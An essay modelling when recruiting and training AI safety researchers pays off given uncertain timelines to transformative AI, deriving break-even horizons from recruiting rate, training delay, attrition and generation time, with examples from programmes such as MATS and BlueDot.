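# Growing the AI safety field when time may be short: compounding models and their break-even points

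## What field-building is and why timelines matter to it

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Technical researchers test new models for dangerous abilities, try to work out what happens inside neural networks, and design training methods and monitoring to catch systems that misbehave. Others in the field draft laws and standards, or advise the governments and companies that will have to apply them. All of this is direct work, meaning research, engineering or policy work that itself reduces risk from AI.

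Field-building means recruiting, training, mentoring and supporting the people who will do direct work. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, shows the range. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses. MATS is a fellowship in which newcomers do research under an experienced mentor, and SPAR arranges similar mentoring remotely. Student groups, such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, reach people earlier. Constellation, in Berkeley, runs a workspace and events where researchers meet. Managing junior researchers and founding organisations that can hire them also count. Much of the money comes from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Asya Bergal, who works on its field-building team, says the team gave away over $150 million in 2025. She calls the work "capacity-building".

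Bergal's team has tried to find out whether career choices are too chaotic for any of this to matter. In 2023 it asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. Of these, 60% listed a programme or organisation that the team was funding, and a quarter listed a university group. This is decent evidence that the programmes reach the right people, but weaker evidence that they add people to the field, because the survey left out those who drifted away and some respondents may have made the same move later anyway. One supporter whom Bergal quotes says a grant and a fellowship made them useful much faster, but that they would probably have ended up in AI governance regardless.

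### Timelines

Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change civilisation. *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives some markers: the AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if its aims were not the ones people meant it to have), it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chooses this threshold because, for many purposes, a plan has to produce results before AI reaches it. The upheaval would probably disrupt anything that came to fruition afterwards.

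A timeline, or horizon, is the number of years, T, from now until transformative AI arrives and further work no longer helps. This definition turns Ord's "disrupted" into a hard stop, which lets us add up the work done before it. The hard stop is a simplification, because the threshold has no sharp edge and a researcher who finishes training a month late might still be of some use. Forecasters disagree widely about T, and Ord's own 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100.

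### One researcher's year

Take a researcher who has next year free. She can spend it on a project of her own, or she can spend it training newcomers. The natural unit for comparing the two is the researcher-year, one year of direct work by one trained researcher. Her own project is worth one of these. (It may also draw people into the field, as good research sometimes does, but leave that aside for a moment.)

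Suppose a researcher spends a year training newcomers, and this brings in one person who would not otherwise have joined the field. The recruit is as able as the researcher but needs another year of study before doing anything useful. These figures are made up, and fairly generous. If transformative AI arrives in two years, the recruit finishes studying just as it arrives, and the researcher has given up a year of her own work for nothing. If it arrives in three years, the recruit contributes one year of research, which makes up for the year the researcher lost. If it arrives in ten, the recruit contributes eight. The training programme is the same in each case, so these results differ only because of the time remaining.

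The usual case for field-building leaves this variable implicit. Bergal describes what people often call the multiplier effect argument, which says that a person can almost double their lifetime impact by spending a little time getting an equally talented friend into direct work for the rest of the friend's life, instead of spending that time on direct work themselves. She calls this the naive case and says that it depends on how good the person's own direct work would have been and how easily one can win over someone of similar talent. The argument also assumes that the friend has many working years left. If both people have forty more years, the figures above give a total of 77 researcher-years, almost double the 40 that the first person would have produced alone. If they have three years, the total is three, the same as the first person would have produced alone.

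Counting careers also hides how much the result depends on the time remaining. 80,000 Hours estimates that BlueDot's courses have reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full-time in AI safety. If the courses made each of those people only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot's team of seven added the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, though a plausible one. Assuming nobody leaves, 100 careers amount to 300 researcher-years if three years remain and 2,000 if twenty remain.

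The wait can last years. In 2015, during Marius Hobbhahn's first week of university, someone gave him a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. He took degrees in cognitive science and computer science, began safety research on the side in 2022, did MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo, which tests AI models for deception. Anyone in 2015 with a five-year horizon would have had to treat that gift as worthless. Another of Bergal's cases went much faster. A student at a retreat was offered a teaching post at a machine-learning bootcamp, had three weeks to learn the material, and moved from there into a research internship.

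Ord argues that some work takes years to pay off, including training students and founding research fields. If only the next three years count, shorter-term options beat most of this work, but over longer periods it can become extremely valuable.

People in the field face this choice, and most choose research. Constellation and Kairos, the organisation behind SPAR, expect programmes to train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows of other kinds. 80,000 Hours reports that IAPS, a policy institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, while only a few qualified people applied to help run it. Bergal thinks that many recent hires at research and policy organisations could found or help lead a field-building organisation, and would do more good there. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood, told her that he did not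 know how many of them could, but that any who could should strongly consider it. He sees MATS and Redwood as representing two philosophies for getting more safety research done, and finds it very unclear which has worked better.

### Stocks, flows and doubling

The number of people in a field is a stock, which can be counted on any given day, while the work they do is a flow, which is measured over a period of time. A hundred researchers who stay for five years supply 500 researcher-years of work. Our researcher's own project adds one researcher-year, next year only, whereas a recruit adds one person to the stock and therefore one researcher-year every year until the recruit leaves or the horizon arrives.

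A stock grows exponentially when each year's addition is a constant share of what is already there. At 20% a year, a field of 1,000 people has 1,200 after one year, 1,440 after two and about 2,070 after four. Its doubling time is ln 2 / ln 1.2, or about 3.8 years, however large the field gets. A field that also started with 1,000 people but gained 200 every year would take five years to double and another ten to double again. The two fields would be almost the same size after two years, at 1,440 and 1,400 people, but after twelve years the first would have about 8,900 and the second 3,400.

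A field can grow quickly for reasons other than recruitment, so recruiters can take credit only for people who would not have joined without them. 80,000 Hours estimates that the number of people working full-time on catastrophic AI risk grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, and it attributes part of that growth to the surge of public interest in AI that came with large language models.

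### The quantities

A handful of numbers decide how the researcher's two options compare. The base case gives most of them a value.

| Quantity | Meaning | Base case |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting rate (b) | Extra researchers, who would not otherwise have joined, gained from one full-time year of field-building | 0.5 a year |
| Training delay (L) | Years from recruitment to useful direct work | 1 year |
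| Attrition rate (a) | Share of researchers who leave the field each year, as a continuous rate | 0.1 a year |
| Generation time (G) | Years from being recruited to being able to recruit and mentor others | 3 years |
| Returns exponent (η) | How output scales with the number of researchers N: output is proportional to N^η | 1 |
| Hazard rate (h) | Chance per year that transformative AI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet | none: the date is known |

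The base case is an illustration, and its values are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, not estimates from data. A recruiting rate of 0.5, half the rate in the example above, means it takes two full-time years of field-building to gain one researcher. An attrition rate of 0.1 means about 9.5% of a group leave within one year and half leave within about seven. A returns exponent of 1 means twice as many researchers produce twice as much; at 0.5, doubling the output would take four times as many researchers.

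These values determine a break-even horizon, the timeline at which a year of field-building produces as many researcher-years as it uses. If the timeline is shorter than that, the researcher should do her project.

Counting in researcher-years also treats all trained researchers as equally good, but the best are far more productive than their peers, so a recruiter who brings in one of them has done much better than the count suggests. Some recruits do more harm than good. According to 80,000 Hours, field-building can backfire by pulling people out of more useful work, bringing in people who do a bad job or alienate allies, or putting off the most capable people, who have other options. Some critics argue that the field as a whole has done harm, for instance by advertising AI's economic potential and so speeding up its development. 80,000 Hours and Bergal both judge that the good outweighs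 the bad. They may well be right, but 80,000 Hours does field-building and Bergal funds it, and neither offers a measurement.

### Two questions, not one

People often confuse the question of when recruiting is worthwhile at all with the question of when recruits of recruits add much to the benefit. The answers differ because only the second depends on the generation time.

In the base case, a newcomer who joins at the end of year one starts useful work at the end of year two and can take on newcomers herself from the end of year four. If she spends a year doing so, her recruits start work at the end of year six. So if transformative AI arrives in five years, the second generation contributes nothing, however good everyone is at recruiting. The first generation will have worked for three years, which alone may have made up for the year spent bringing them in.

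Generations can turn over faster than this. Ryan Kidd took part in the MATS pilot programme as a physics PhD student and, during its research phase, sent a co-organiser a document on how he would improve the programme. He then joined the organising team and has co-led MATS since late 2022.

The word "compounding" tends to blur the two questions. Ord names compounding growth as a major reason why long projects can have very large multipliers. His example is Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. He co-founded it in 2009, and it has passed 10,000 members in 17 years. But a mentor who trains one student, who then does research for fifteen years, has also multiplied her effort many times over, without any compounding. So recruiting may be worthwhile even if the field can't keep doubling.

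### Where the models come from

The models began as arguments about social movements, chiefly effective altruism, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. Wage argued in *The haste consideration* (2012) that two years spent winning over one equally effective person could match the whole of one's later career. Writing for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, Ord expected movements to grow exponentially and then level off, so he favoured growth work early and direct work later. He assumed that most of the risk from AI lay 25 to 35 years away. Cotton-Barratt modelled people's awareness of a movement and their inclination towards it in *How valuable is movement growth?* (2015). In 2021 Ryan Carey reported in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* that growth had slowed and that hardly anyone still believed Wage's argument. Sempere applied economic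 theory in a draft, *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (2020), and in a model that he and Philip Trammell summarised in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (2021). In the model with Trammell, labour shrinks as people leave, and the movement divides it between direct work and recruiting, with no deadline. Cook and Corlouer included a deadline in their model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (2022). They used optimal control, the mathematics of choosing a whole schedule over time, to ask how fast a funder should spend when AI might arrive in any year. Their model has around 40 inputs, and Cook, who estimated them, reports having spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more".

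## The simplest model and its break-even point

Wage argued that resources for improving the world are worth far more to people who have them sooner, and he called this the haste consideration. He asked readers who wanted to do as much good as possible how long they would need, working full-time, to persuade one person at least as effective as themselves to do the same. He thought most people could manage it in under two years if they were strategic, though he gave no data.

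He then compared two worlds. In the first, an altruist does nothing useful for two years, then spends the rest of her life improving the world. In the second, she spends the two years recruiting one equal who would otherwise have done nothing altruistic, then stops. The second world is at least as good, because the recruit does everything she would have done. So two years of recruiting can be worth as much as the rest of her career.

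Many people object that the altruist in the first world might have gone on to recruit ten others. Wage replies that the recruit is stipulated to be at least as good as she is at improving the world, so the recruit must do something at least as good as recruiting those ten. The reply is valid, but it assumes a lot about the recruit. In *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, Carey points out that recruits tend to stick with the ideas they joined for, even after the recruiter has moved on to something better. A commenter answered with an example in which a year of recruiting produces two years of work, the recruiter later finds a cause ten times as good, and only a quarter of the recruits follow. That still leaves half a year of work on the better cause, worth five times what the recruiter's own year would have achieved on the old one. Carey accepted that this changed his view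 of the point, but he still thought recruiting was a poor way to deal with uncertainty about what to do.

An end date weakens the argument if the recruit needs training. Suppose transformative AI arrives T years after the altruist begins. If her recruit can start work at once, the recruit has T − 2 years, as many as the altruist would have had in the first world, and the substitution still holds. If the recruit needs a year of training, only T − 3 years remain. The lost year would matter little in a forty-year career, but at T = 4 it is half of the two years the recruit was supposed to contribute.

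The end date also shortens "the rest of your life", as it does in the multiplier effect argument. In the first world the altruist wastes her first two years, but in practice she could spend them on research and complete two researcher-years. A recruit who needs a year of training can match that only if the timeline is at least five years, so on a four-year timeline the altruist should do the research.

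A near deadline also strengthens the haste consideration by making a head start more valuable, provided that recruits have enough time to make up for the effort of finding them. Brian Tomasik, an essayist on altruism, objects in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited* that movements stop growing, so an early start mostly brings forward a plateau that the movement would have reached anyway. In his example, a quantity grows from 1 to 50 over nine periods and then stays at 50 for another fourteen. Starting one period ahead raises the total over all 23 periods from 884 to 933, or by only 5.5%. But if everything ends after the fifth period, the same head start raises the total from 28 to 51, or by 82%. Tomasik allows that naive haste may be roughly right if artificial general intelligence comes soon and growth doesn't level off too quickly.

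### One generation of recruits

How much time is enough? Suppose that recruits only ever do research, and that nobody leaves the field. A year of recruiting costs the recruiter one researcher-year. It brings in b researchers, who spend L years training and then work until the end, so it yields

b(T − L) researcher-years.

Setting this equal to the cost of 1 gives the break-even horizon:

T = L + 1/b.

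In the base case, the break-even time is 1 + 1/0.5 = 3 years. The term 1/b is the time it takes to gain one recruit, so recruiting breaks even once the recruit has finished training and then worked for as long as the recruiter spent finding them. Wage's two years per recruit correspond to b = 0.5, as in the base case.

| Recruiting rate (b) | Full-time years to gain one researcher | Break-even horizon, with L = 1 | Yield of a year's recruiting if T = 3 | Yield if T = 10 |
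|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 5 years | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 years | 1 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 years | 2 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 years | 4 | 18 |

This formula measures time from the day the recruits join. Someone who counts from the start of a year of recruiting has to add as much as a year, because recruits may not join until the end. That is why the altruist above, who gains her one recruit after two years, breaks even at five years rather than three. The difference is negligible for short stretches of work, so the formula is most useful for deciding what to do next week. Recruiting is the better use of that week if more than L + 1/b years remain.

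Raising a low recruiting rate shortens the break-even horizon much more than raising a high one. Going from 0.25 to 0.5 shortens it by two years, while going from 1 to 2 shortens it by six months. No recruiting rate can bring it below the training delay.

A common defence of field-building under short timelines appears in the discussion under Bergal's 2026 essay, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. One commenter reports that newcomers, even some university students, often do useful work within a year, and concludes that most such programmes still look very good on very short timelines. The observation may well be right, but it concerns only L. If training takes six months instead of a year, the base-case break-even horizon falls from 3 years to 2.5, because finding each recruit still takes two years of somebody's time. With eighteen months left and six months of training, each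 year of recruiting would have to bring in at least one extra researcher to break even.

### Letting recruits recruit

Wage's advice has no stopping point. If two years of recruiting beat a career for the recruiter, they also do for the recruit, so if everyone followed the advice literally, nobody would do the work. Ord, in a comment that Tomasik quotes, rejects the comparison with a pyramid scheme because nobody benefits privately from the people below them. He compares the recruiters to Google's founders, who could reasonably spend some of their time hiring people to code, and then hiring people to do the hiring. But somebody eventually has to do the work itself, and a deadline lets us calculate when to switch to it from recruiting.

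Let N be the number of researchers and u the share of their effort that goes into recruiting. Ignoring the training delay for the moment, the field grows according to

dN/dt = b·u·N,

and it produces research at a rate of (1 − u)·N. With u = 1 and b = 0.5, it grows by about 65% a year and does no research at all. The problem is to choose u at every moment so as to get the most research by the end.

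It is easiest to start from the end and work backwards.

1. Let V be the number of researcher-years that one extra researcher would add between now and the end, including the work of anyone she goes on to recruit. At the very end, V is zero.
2. A researcher with a free week can do a week of research. If she recruits instead, she gains b weeks' worth of new researchers per week, each worth V. Recruiting is better if b·V is greater than 1, which means V must be greater than 1/b.
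3. Near the end V is small, so everyone should do research. An extra researcher would also do research until the end, so V is simply the time remaining.
4. V therefore reaches 1/b when 1/b years remain. Before that it is larger still, since someone who joins earlier can do everything a later arrival can and has time to spare.

So the best plan is to recruit full-time until 1/b years remain and then do only research. Someone who joins with three years left and trains for one can work for only two. If training takes L years, recruiting should therefore stop when L + 1/b years remain instead.

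The comparison in step 2 doesn't depend on how many other people are recruiting. If recruiting is the better use of one person's week, it is the better use of everyone's, and there is no reason to mix the two activities.

The same answer follows from a general rule in *Why wait* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), which covers decisions from retirement to animal foraging. The paper shows that one should wait while a reward is growing faster than the discount on it, and act when the two rates are equal. Here the reward for waiting is a larger field, which grows at rate b, and the discount is the share of the remaining research years that waiting uses up. Another year of waiting uses up about a tenth of those years when ten are left, but half when two are left. At b = 0.5, the two rates are equal with two years left.

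If b = 0.5, L = 0 and T = 10, the field should therefore recruit for eight years and do research for two. After eight years, one person has become about 55 people, who produce about 109 researcher-years in the remaining two. If that person had done research throughout, they would have produced 10. Switching after six years gives 80 researcher-years, and switching after nine gives 90. These figures follow from the assumed values and are not estimates for the real field.

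Biologists worked out the same rule decades ago. An annual plant can use what its leaves produce to grow more leaves or to make seeds, but only the seeds count when the season ends. Koshkin, Zalles and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal allocation in annual plants with density dependent fitness*, describe the standard result for a season of fixed length, which is that the plant should only grow at first and then only reproduce. They find the best schedule for their own, more complicated model by comparing the value of a little more leaf with that of a little more seed, much as step 2 compares recruiting with research. In Macevicz and Oster's equivalent model for wasps, bumble bees and some other social insects, a colony produces only workers and then abruptly switches to producing only males and future queens. The best moment to switch depends only on the length of the season, how productive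 the workers are and how long they live, as Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues explain in *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* (2007).

### Compounding and the break-even point

The break-even horizon is L + 1/b whether or not recruits can themselves recruit, even though each recruit is worth more when they can. The table shows why, for one starting researcher with b = 0.5 and no training delay. In the middle column, she recruits until two years remain, while her recruits only do research. In the last column, her recruits also recruit, and so do their own recruits.

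| Years until transformative AI (T) | Researcher-years if nobody recruits | If only the first researcher recruits | If recruits recruit too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.25 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 26 | 109 |
| 20 | 20 | 101 | about 16,200 |

At two years all three plans give the same result. Someone who joins with exactly two years left arrives just as recruiting stops being worthwhile. She will never recruit anyone, so her value is the same as in the one-generation model. This is always true of the last recruits worth having, so compounding only adds value to earlier recruits, who were already worth having.

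The break-even point doesn't depend on the generation time, for the same reason. In the base case, a newcomer can't recruit until three years after joining, and recruiting is then worthwhile only if more than three years remain, so she must have joined with more than six years left. With between three and six years left, recruiting is worthwhile, but compounding adds nothing.

Doubts about exponential growth therefore matter little on a five-year timeline, provided that the next year of recruiting would bring in half a researcher. On a twenty-year timeline, almost all of the projected gain comes from compounding, so anyone who doubts compounding should discount most of that gain.

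### Why the plan is not credible

The figure of 109 is not credible, and 16,200 is even less so. A field of 1,000 people that started the plan with ten years left would have about 55,000 members by the time it switched. If it started with twenty years left, it would have eight million.

Small fields can grow fast. *Building the field of AI safety* puts AI safety's growth between 2017 and 2025 at 3,000%, which averages about 54% a year. But recruiting was not the only cause, and multiplying a few dozen people by thirty is much easier than multiplying a thousand by thirty. According to *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, the effective altruism movement started out at a similar pace, growing by more than 50% a year around 2010, but slowed to only about 10% a year in 2018–2020.

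Tomasik checks this reasoning against the past. If an activist movement of the 1970s was growing by 50% a year, a year of work in 1975 would be worth 58 years of work in 1985 and more than 190,000 in 2005. He thinks this is believable only for very rare people, such as Peter Singer, who helped found the modern Western animal-rights movement. Even in Singer's case, he presumes the movement would have emerged in some form without him.

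Much of the projected growth also comes from the equation's assumption that recruits arrive gradually from the first day and immediately begin recruiting others. If each person instead needs two full years to produce one recruit, as in Wage's story, the field doubles every two years. After eight years it has 16 people, not 55, and their two years of research come to 32 researcher-years. The average recruiting rate is the same in both versions, but the output is more than two thirds lower in the second.

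A constant recruiting rate is doubtful even for one person. Carey found that the people who did the most good with him, or because of him, were among his closest friends from school and a local discussion group. His later efforts at persuasion made less difference, and they seemed to him to have had less impact than his direct work. He roughly advises students that the right amount of recruiting may be one full-time month for some and a year for others, whereas the plan above calls for eight years.

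It also calls for eight years without any research, and Ord raises a good objection to that in his comment. He expects that a group that only recruited people to recruit more people wouldn't achieve much lasting growth, even if it promised to start the real work later. He thinks it would attract far more people if it spent a large part of its time, perhaps half, on the work itself. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood, also regards research and field-building as complements, in a statement Bergal quotes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. He thinks researchers should spend more of their time on field-building, but he doesn't recommend that they stop doing research. If Ord and Greenblatt are right, b falls as u approaches 1, and the best plan mixes the two activities.

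The abrupt switch is also mathematically fragile, because it depends on research output and growth both being proportional to the number of people involved. Tannira and Bettencourt show that it is best to cash everything in at once when rewards are proportional to the amount cashed in, but better to spread it out over time when returns diminish. The insect literature has a similar result for growth. *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies* describes the all-or-nothing schedule as a general principle for annual organisms whose productivity rises in proportion to their size, and cites models in which other relationships favour growing and reproducing at the same time.

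Mitesser and colleagues list wasps, bumble bees and halictid bees whose colonies shift gradually from producing workers to producing males and queens, so that for a time they produce both. The usual explanation was that colonies were hedging against seasons of unpredictable length, but when the team added realistic variation to the model, it still produced an abrupt switch. They suggest that limits on colony growth or conflict between queens and workers might explain the gradual shift instead. The rule can therefore fail even in the setting for which biologists devised it, though we can't learn from insects how to run a research field.

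More realistic versions of the model change its assumptions one at a time. People leave the field, and newcomers take longer to become mentors than to become researchers. Good recruits may become harder to find, and each additional researcher may add less than the one before. Research done now may be worth more or less than research done later. The schedule also depends on a deadline that nobody knows.

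### Recruiting at a steady rate

A real field is unlikely to stop all research for years and then stop all recruiting on a set date. Suppose it keeps a fixed share s of its people on recruiting throughout, and there is no training delay. It then grows at rate b·s, and each starting researcher accounts for

(1 − s)(e^(bsT) − 1)/(bs)

researcher-years by the end, compared with T if nobody recruits. When s is small, the two are equal at a horizon of about 2/b, twice the break-even horizon for a single week of recruiting. The recruiting is spread evenly over the whole period, so on average it takes place with half the time left. With b = 0.5 the horizon is four years, and the losses from recruiting in the last two years cancel out the gains from the first two.

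The break-even horizon is a little longer when a larger share of the field recruits. With b = 0.5, it is about 4.3 years if a fifth of the field recruits and about five years if half does, as Ord suggested. A training delay lengthens it more. With a year of training and a small recruiting share, the horizon is about 5.8 years, compared with three years for the next week of recruiting.

The two figures are answers to different questions, and people whose timelines fall between them could easily draw the wrong conclusion from either. Suppose transformative AI is five years away and the base case holds. A small programme would produce more researcher-years than it used if it ran for two years and its staff then moved into research. If it instead stayed the same size and ran until transformative AI arrived, it would use more than it produced, and someone who considered only that case might conclude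 that the field shouldn't start it.

Stopping recruitment at the right time matters even more on longer timelines. With ten years to go, b = 0.5 and no training delay, a field that keeps a fifth of its people on recruiting produces about 14 researcher-years per starting researcher. The best fixed share, nearly three quarters, produces about 28. Recruiting first and then switching to research produces 109, because all the recruiting happens while recruits still have time to do more research than was given up to recruit them. Timing the switch this well requires knowing when the end will come.

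## Training time and people leaving

The break-even horizon of L + 1/b assumes that every recruit who finishes training stays until transformative AI arrives. Some will leave earlier, for example because they run out of grant money, lose interest or take a better-paid job elsewhere. The simplest model therefore credits their recruiters with years of work that never happen.

Suppose researchers leave at a constant rate a. After t years of work, a share e^(−at) of any group remains, so a recruit who trains for L years contributes on average

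(1 − e^(−a(T − L)))/a researcher-years

before the end, rather than T − L. A year of recruiting brings in b such people and costs one researcher-year. The two balance when

T = L − ln(1 − a/b)/a.

In the base case, the break-even horizon is 1 − ln(0.8)/0.1, or 3.2 years, compared with 3 years if nobody leaves. It rises to 3.5 years if people also leave at the same rate during their year of training. The training delay, L, always adds its own length to the horizon, so the table shows only the time after L.

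| Recruiting rate (b) | No attrition | a = 0.1 | a = 0.2 | a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.0 years | 5.1 years | 8.0 years | never |
| 0.5 | 2.0 years | 2.2 years | 2.6 years | 3.1 years |
| 1 | 1.0 year | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

Attrition matters mainly when recruiting is slow. If it takes one year to find a recruit, that recruit only has to stay a little over a year to make up for the time spent, and few people leave that soon. But when finding a recruit takes four years, breaking even requires at least four years of work, and at an attrition rate of 0.2 more than half of recruits leave before then. When the attrition rate a is small, it lengthens the horizon by roughly a/(2b²), so halving the recruiting rate b roughly quadruples the extra wait.

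If a is at least as high as b, recruiting never produces a net gain in research time, even if transformative AI never comes. A researcher who leaves at rate a stays for 1/a years on average, and finding her takes 1/b years, so the search takes at least as long as her average stay. Letting recruits recruit doesn't help, because the same is true of everyone they find.

Attrition also limits how much a year of recruiting can achieve. In the base case, one generation of recruits can never contribute more than b/a, or 5, researcher-years for each year spent finding them. With ten years remaining, they contribute about 3, compared with 4.5 if nobody left the field.

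### How fast a field can grow

Training time and departures hurt compounding more than they hurt the break-even point, because newcomers need time before they can mentor anyone and some leave before then. Recruiting alone can sustain the fastest growth when everyone who can mentor does so full-time and nobody does research.

Let the field grow at a continuous rate r. The people who become mentors today joined G years ago. The field was smaller then, by a factor of e^(−rG), so fewer people were joining, and only a share e^(−aG) of those who joined are still around. For each existing mentor, the pool of mentors therefore gains b·e^(−(r + a)G) people a year and loses a. The difference between the gain and the loss is the growth rate, which gives

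r + a = b·e^(−(r + a)G).

Since r appears on both sides of the equation, we have to solve for it numerically. These are the results for b = 0.5 and a = 0.1.

| Generation time (G) | Continuous growth rate (r) | Growth over a full year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0.40 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| 1 year | 0.25 | 29% | 2.8 years |
| 3 years | 0.14 | 15% | 4.9 years |
| 5 years | 0.09 | 10% | 7.6 years |

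At the same recruiting rate, the simplest model had the field growing by 65% a year. Attrition reduces that to 49%, and adding a three-year wait before mentoring reduces it further, to 15%. Cutting that wait to one year would raise growth about as much as doubling the recruiting rate.

The sum r + a depends only on b and G, so each extra percentage point of attrition lowers the growth rate by one point. With a generation time of three years, raising the attrition rate a from 0.1 to 0.2 lengthens the doubling time from 4.9 years to more than 16, but moves the break-even horizon only from 3.2 years to 3.6. A precise estimate of retention therefore matters less to someone with a short timeline than to someone planning for twenty years.

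The real field has grown much faster than the equation allows in the base case. To match its average growth of about 54% a year between 2017 and 2025, with a three-year generation time, each mentor would have had to bring in about 2.6 people a year and do nothing else. With a one-year generation time, 0.9 people a year would have been enough. Generations were probably short, and many people probably arrived without a mentor. However, only growth that comes from mentors keeps compounding by itself.

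### Counting the generations

Most mentors in the field also do research, so an example with less intensive mentoring is closer to practice. In this example, one recruit needs a year of training and can mentor after three. From then on she brings in 0.25 people a year without giving up any research. Her recruits do the same, and nobody leaves. The table counts the researcher-years that each generation completes by the end.

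| Years from her joining to transformative AI | The recruit herself | People she recruits | People they recruit | All later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 20 | 19 | 32 | 22.9 | 7.1 |

On a five-year timeline there is almost no compounding, because even her first recruits finish training only a year before the end. On a ten-year timeline, later generations add about 4.8 researcher-years to her own 9. On a twenty-year timeline, they add about 62 to her 19, and nearly half of that comes from people she never met.

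These figures are calculated from assumed values, and the twenty-year row is sensitive to those assumptions. If everyone leaves at the base-case rate of 0.1, counted from the day they join, her own contribution over twenty years falls from 19 researcher-years to about 8, and that of later generations falls from 62 to about 14. A shorter generation time raises the totals, but it has limited effect on a short timeline. If she could mentor after one year instead of three, later generations would still add only 1.2 researcher-years to her 4 by year five.

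Mentoring can take little time from a mentor's research, so assuming that it takes none may be less generous than it seems. In a survey of its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS found that the median scholar's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them. Programme staff did much of the remaining support work, including weekly check-ins on each project's progress. Recruiting therefore takes staff time as well as mentors' time.

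### How soon recruits do useful work

The base case sets the training delay at one year. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, one commenter added that even some high-school students do useful work sooner than that. But another, who had reported quick starts among university students, accepted that short timelines weaken the case for programmes aimed at school-age people. In the essay, Shlegeris also describes quick results, saying he feels that the field is somewhat better off every year because of capacity-building from that year or the year before.

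Programme calendars are consistent with a training delay of about a year. The summer 2026 MATS fellowship lasts 12 weeks, and about three quarters of fellows then continue for another 6 to 12 months. Fellows do research throughout, so some of this time counts as useful work. MATS reports that about 75% of scholars in its spring 2024 extension published their research in some form, whether as a paper, blog post or codebase.

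That group also gives a rough idea of how long people take to reach steady work. Their main research phase began in January 2024, and MATS followed up about eleven months later, in December. Of the 18 people who answered, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, 22% were doing some safety-related work, and 17% had no job. However, a third of the 18 were independent researchers, and MATS notes that most scholars who were considering independent research worried about its stability.

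These scholars already had relevant training in January. In a 2023 account of its approach, MATS says that its median scholar was a master's or PhD student in a technical subject, and that applicants needed background knowledge equivalent to an introductory course on AI safety. Somebody had already spent time getting them that far. The delay is longer, sometimes much longer, if it is measured from when a person first takes the problem seriously.

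Neel Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, describes his start in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. After finishing his degree in 2020, he spent a year on three AI safety internships. He thinks his work in the first was "kind of useless impact wise" and that the second wasn't particularly impactful either, although it taught him real skills and showed him that the career existed. He then joined Anthropic, where he found a good mentor and a research area that suited him. The delay before he did impactful work was at least a year from when he entered the field full-time, and several years from when he first encountered these ideas as a teenager.

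Some people also go through more than one programme. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of past participants in nine fellowships, all of which he thought could lead straight to a job. He found that 11% had gone on to another fellowship. The share was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA, a fellowship based in Cambridge. Clay considers this inefficient. A commenter replied that a fellowship is mostly funding and mentorship for a change of career, which might take three months for some people and six for others. That seems right, and people who need two fellowships have a longer L.

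A one-year delay is therefore reasonable for a programme that takes graduate students with some background, but too short for a group that recruits first-year undergraduates, some of whom will finish their degrees before doing anything else. With a four-year delay and the other base-case values, the break-even horizon is 6.2 years. An organiser with a five-year timeline could sensibly run the graduate programme and close the undergraduate group, even if both were equally good at persuading people.

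The delay may also be growing, because newcomers have to become more useful than the AI systems that could do the same job. One commenter on Bergal's essay, whose timelines point to 2028, guesses that perhaps half of the people who start serious work on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with frontier systems in research ability. If half of all recruits never contribute, the effective recruiting rate falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the break-even horizon rises from 3.2 years to 6.1. On that commenter's timeline, training researchers from scratch would no longer break even.

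Others in the discussion disagreed. One argued that very little of the field's impact comes from research, and that newcomers don't need five years of experience to contribute, especially now that AI models can fill gaps in what they know. The original commenter conceded that their own argument applies much less to policy and communications, but still expected that people managing groups of AI agents without some minimum of context would soon lose their jobs to another agent. Nobody offered data, so the guess of one half deserves little weight as a number, but the mechanism is plausible and counts most against the slowest routes into research.

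### How soon alumni mentor others

The formal requirements for mentoring are low. Kairos invites graduate students and people with full-time research experience, such as a MATS or GovAI fellowship, to apply as mentors for SPAR's three-month projects. Under these requirements, someone could go from fellow to mentor within a year. Alumni also take on smaller tasks quickly. In the winter 2023–24 programme at MATS, ten alumni graded the current scholars' research plans, and several were among those who led weekly discussions on strategy.

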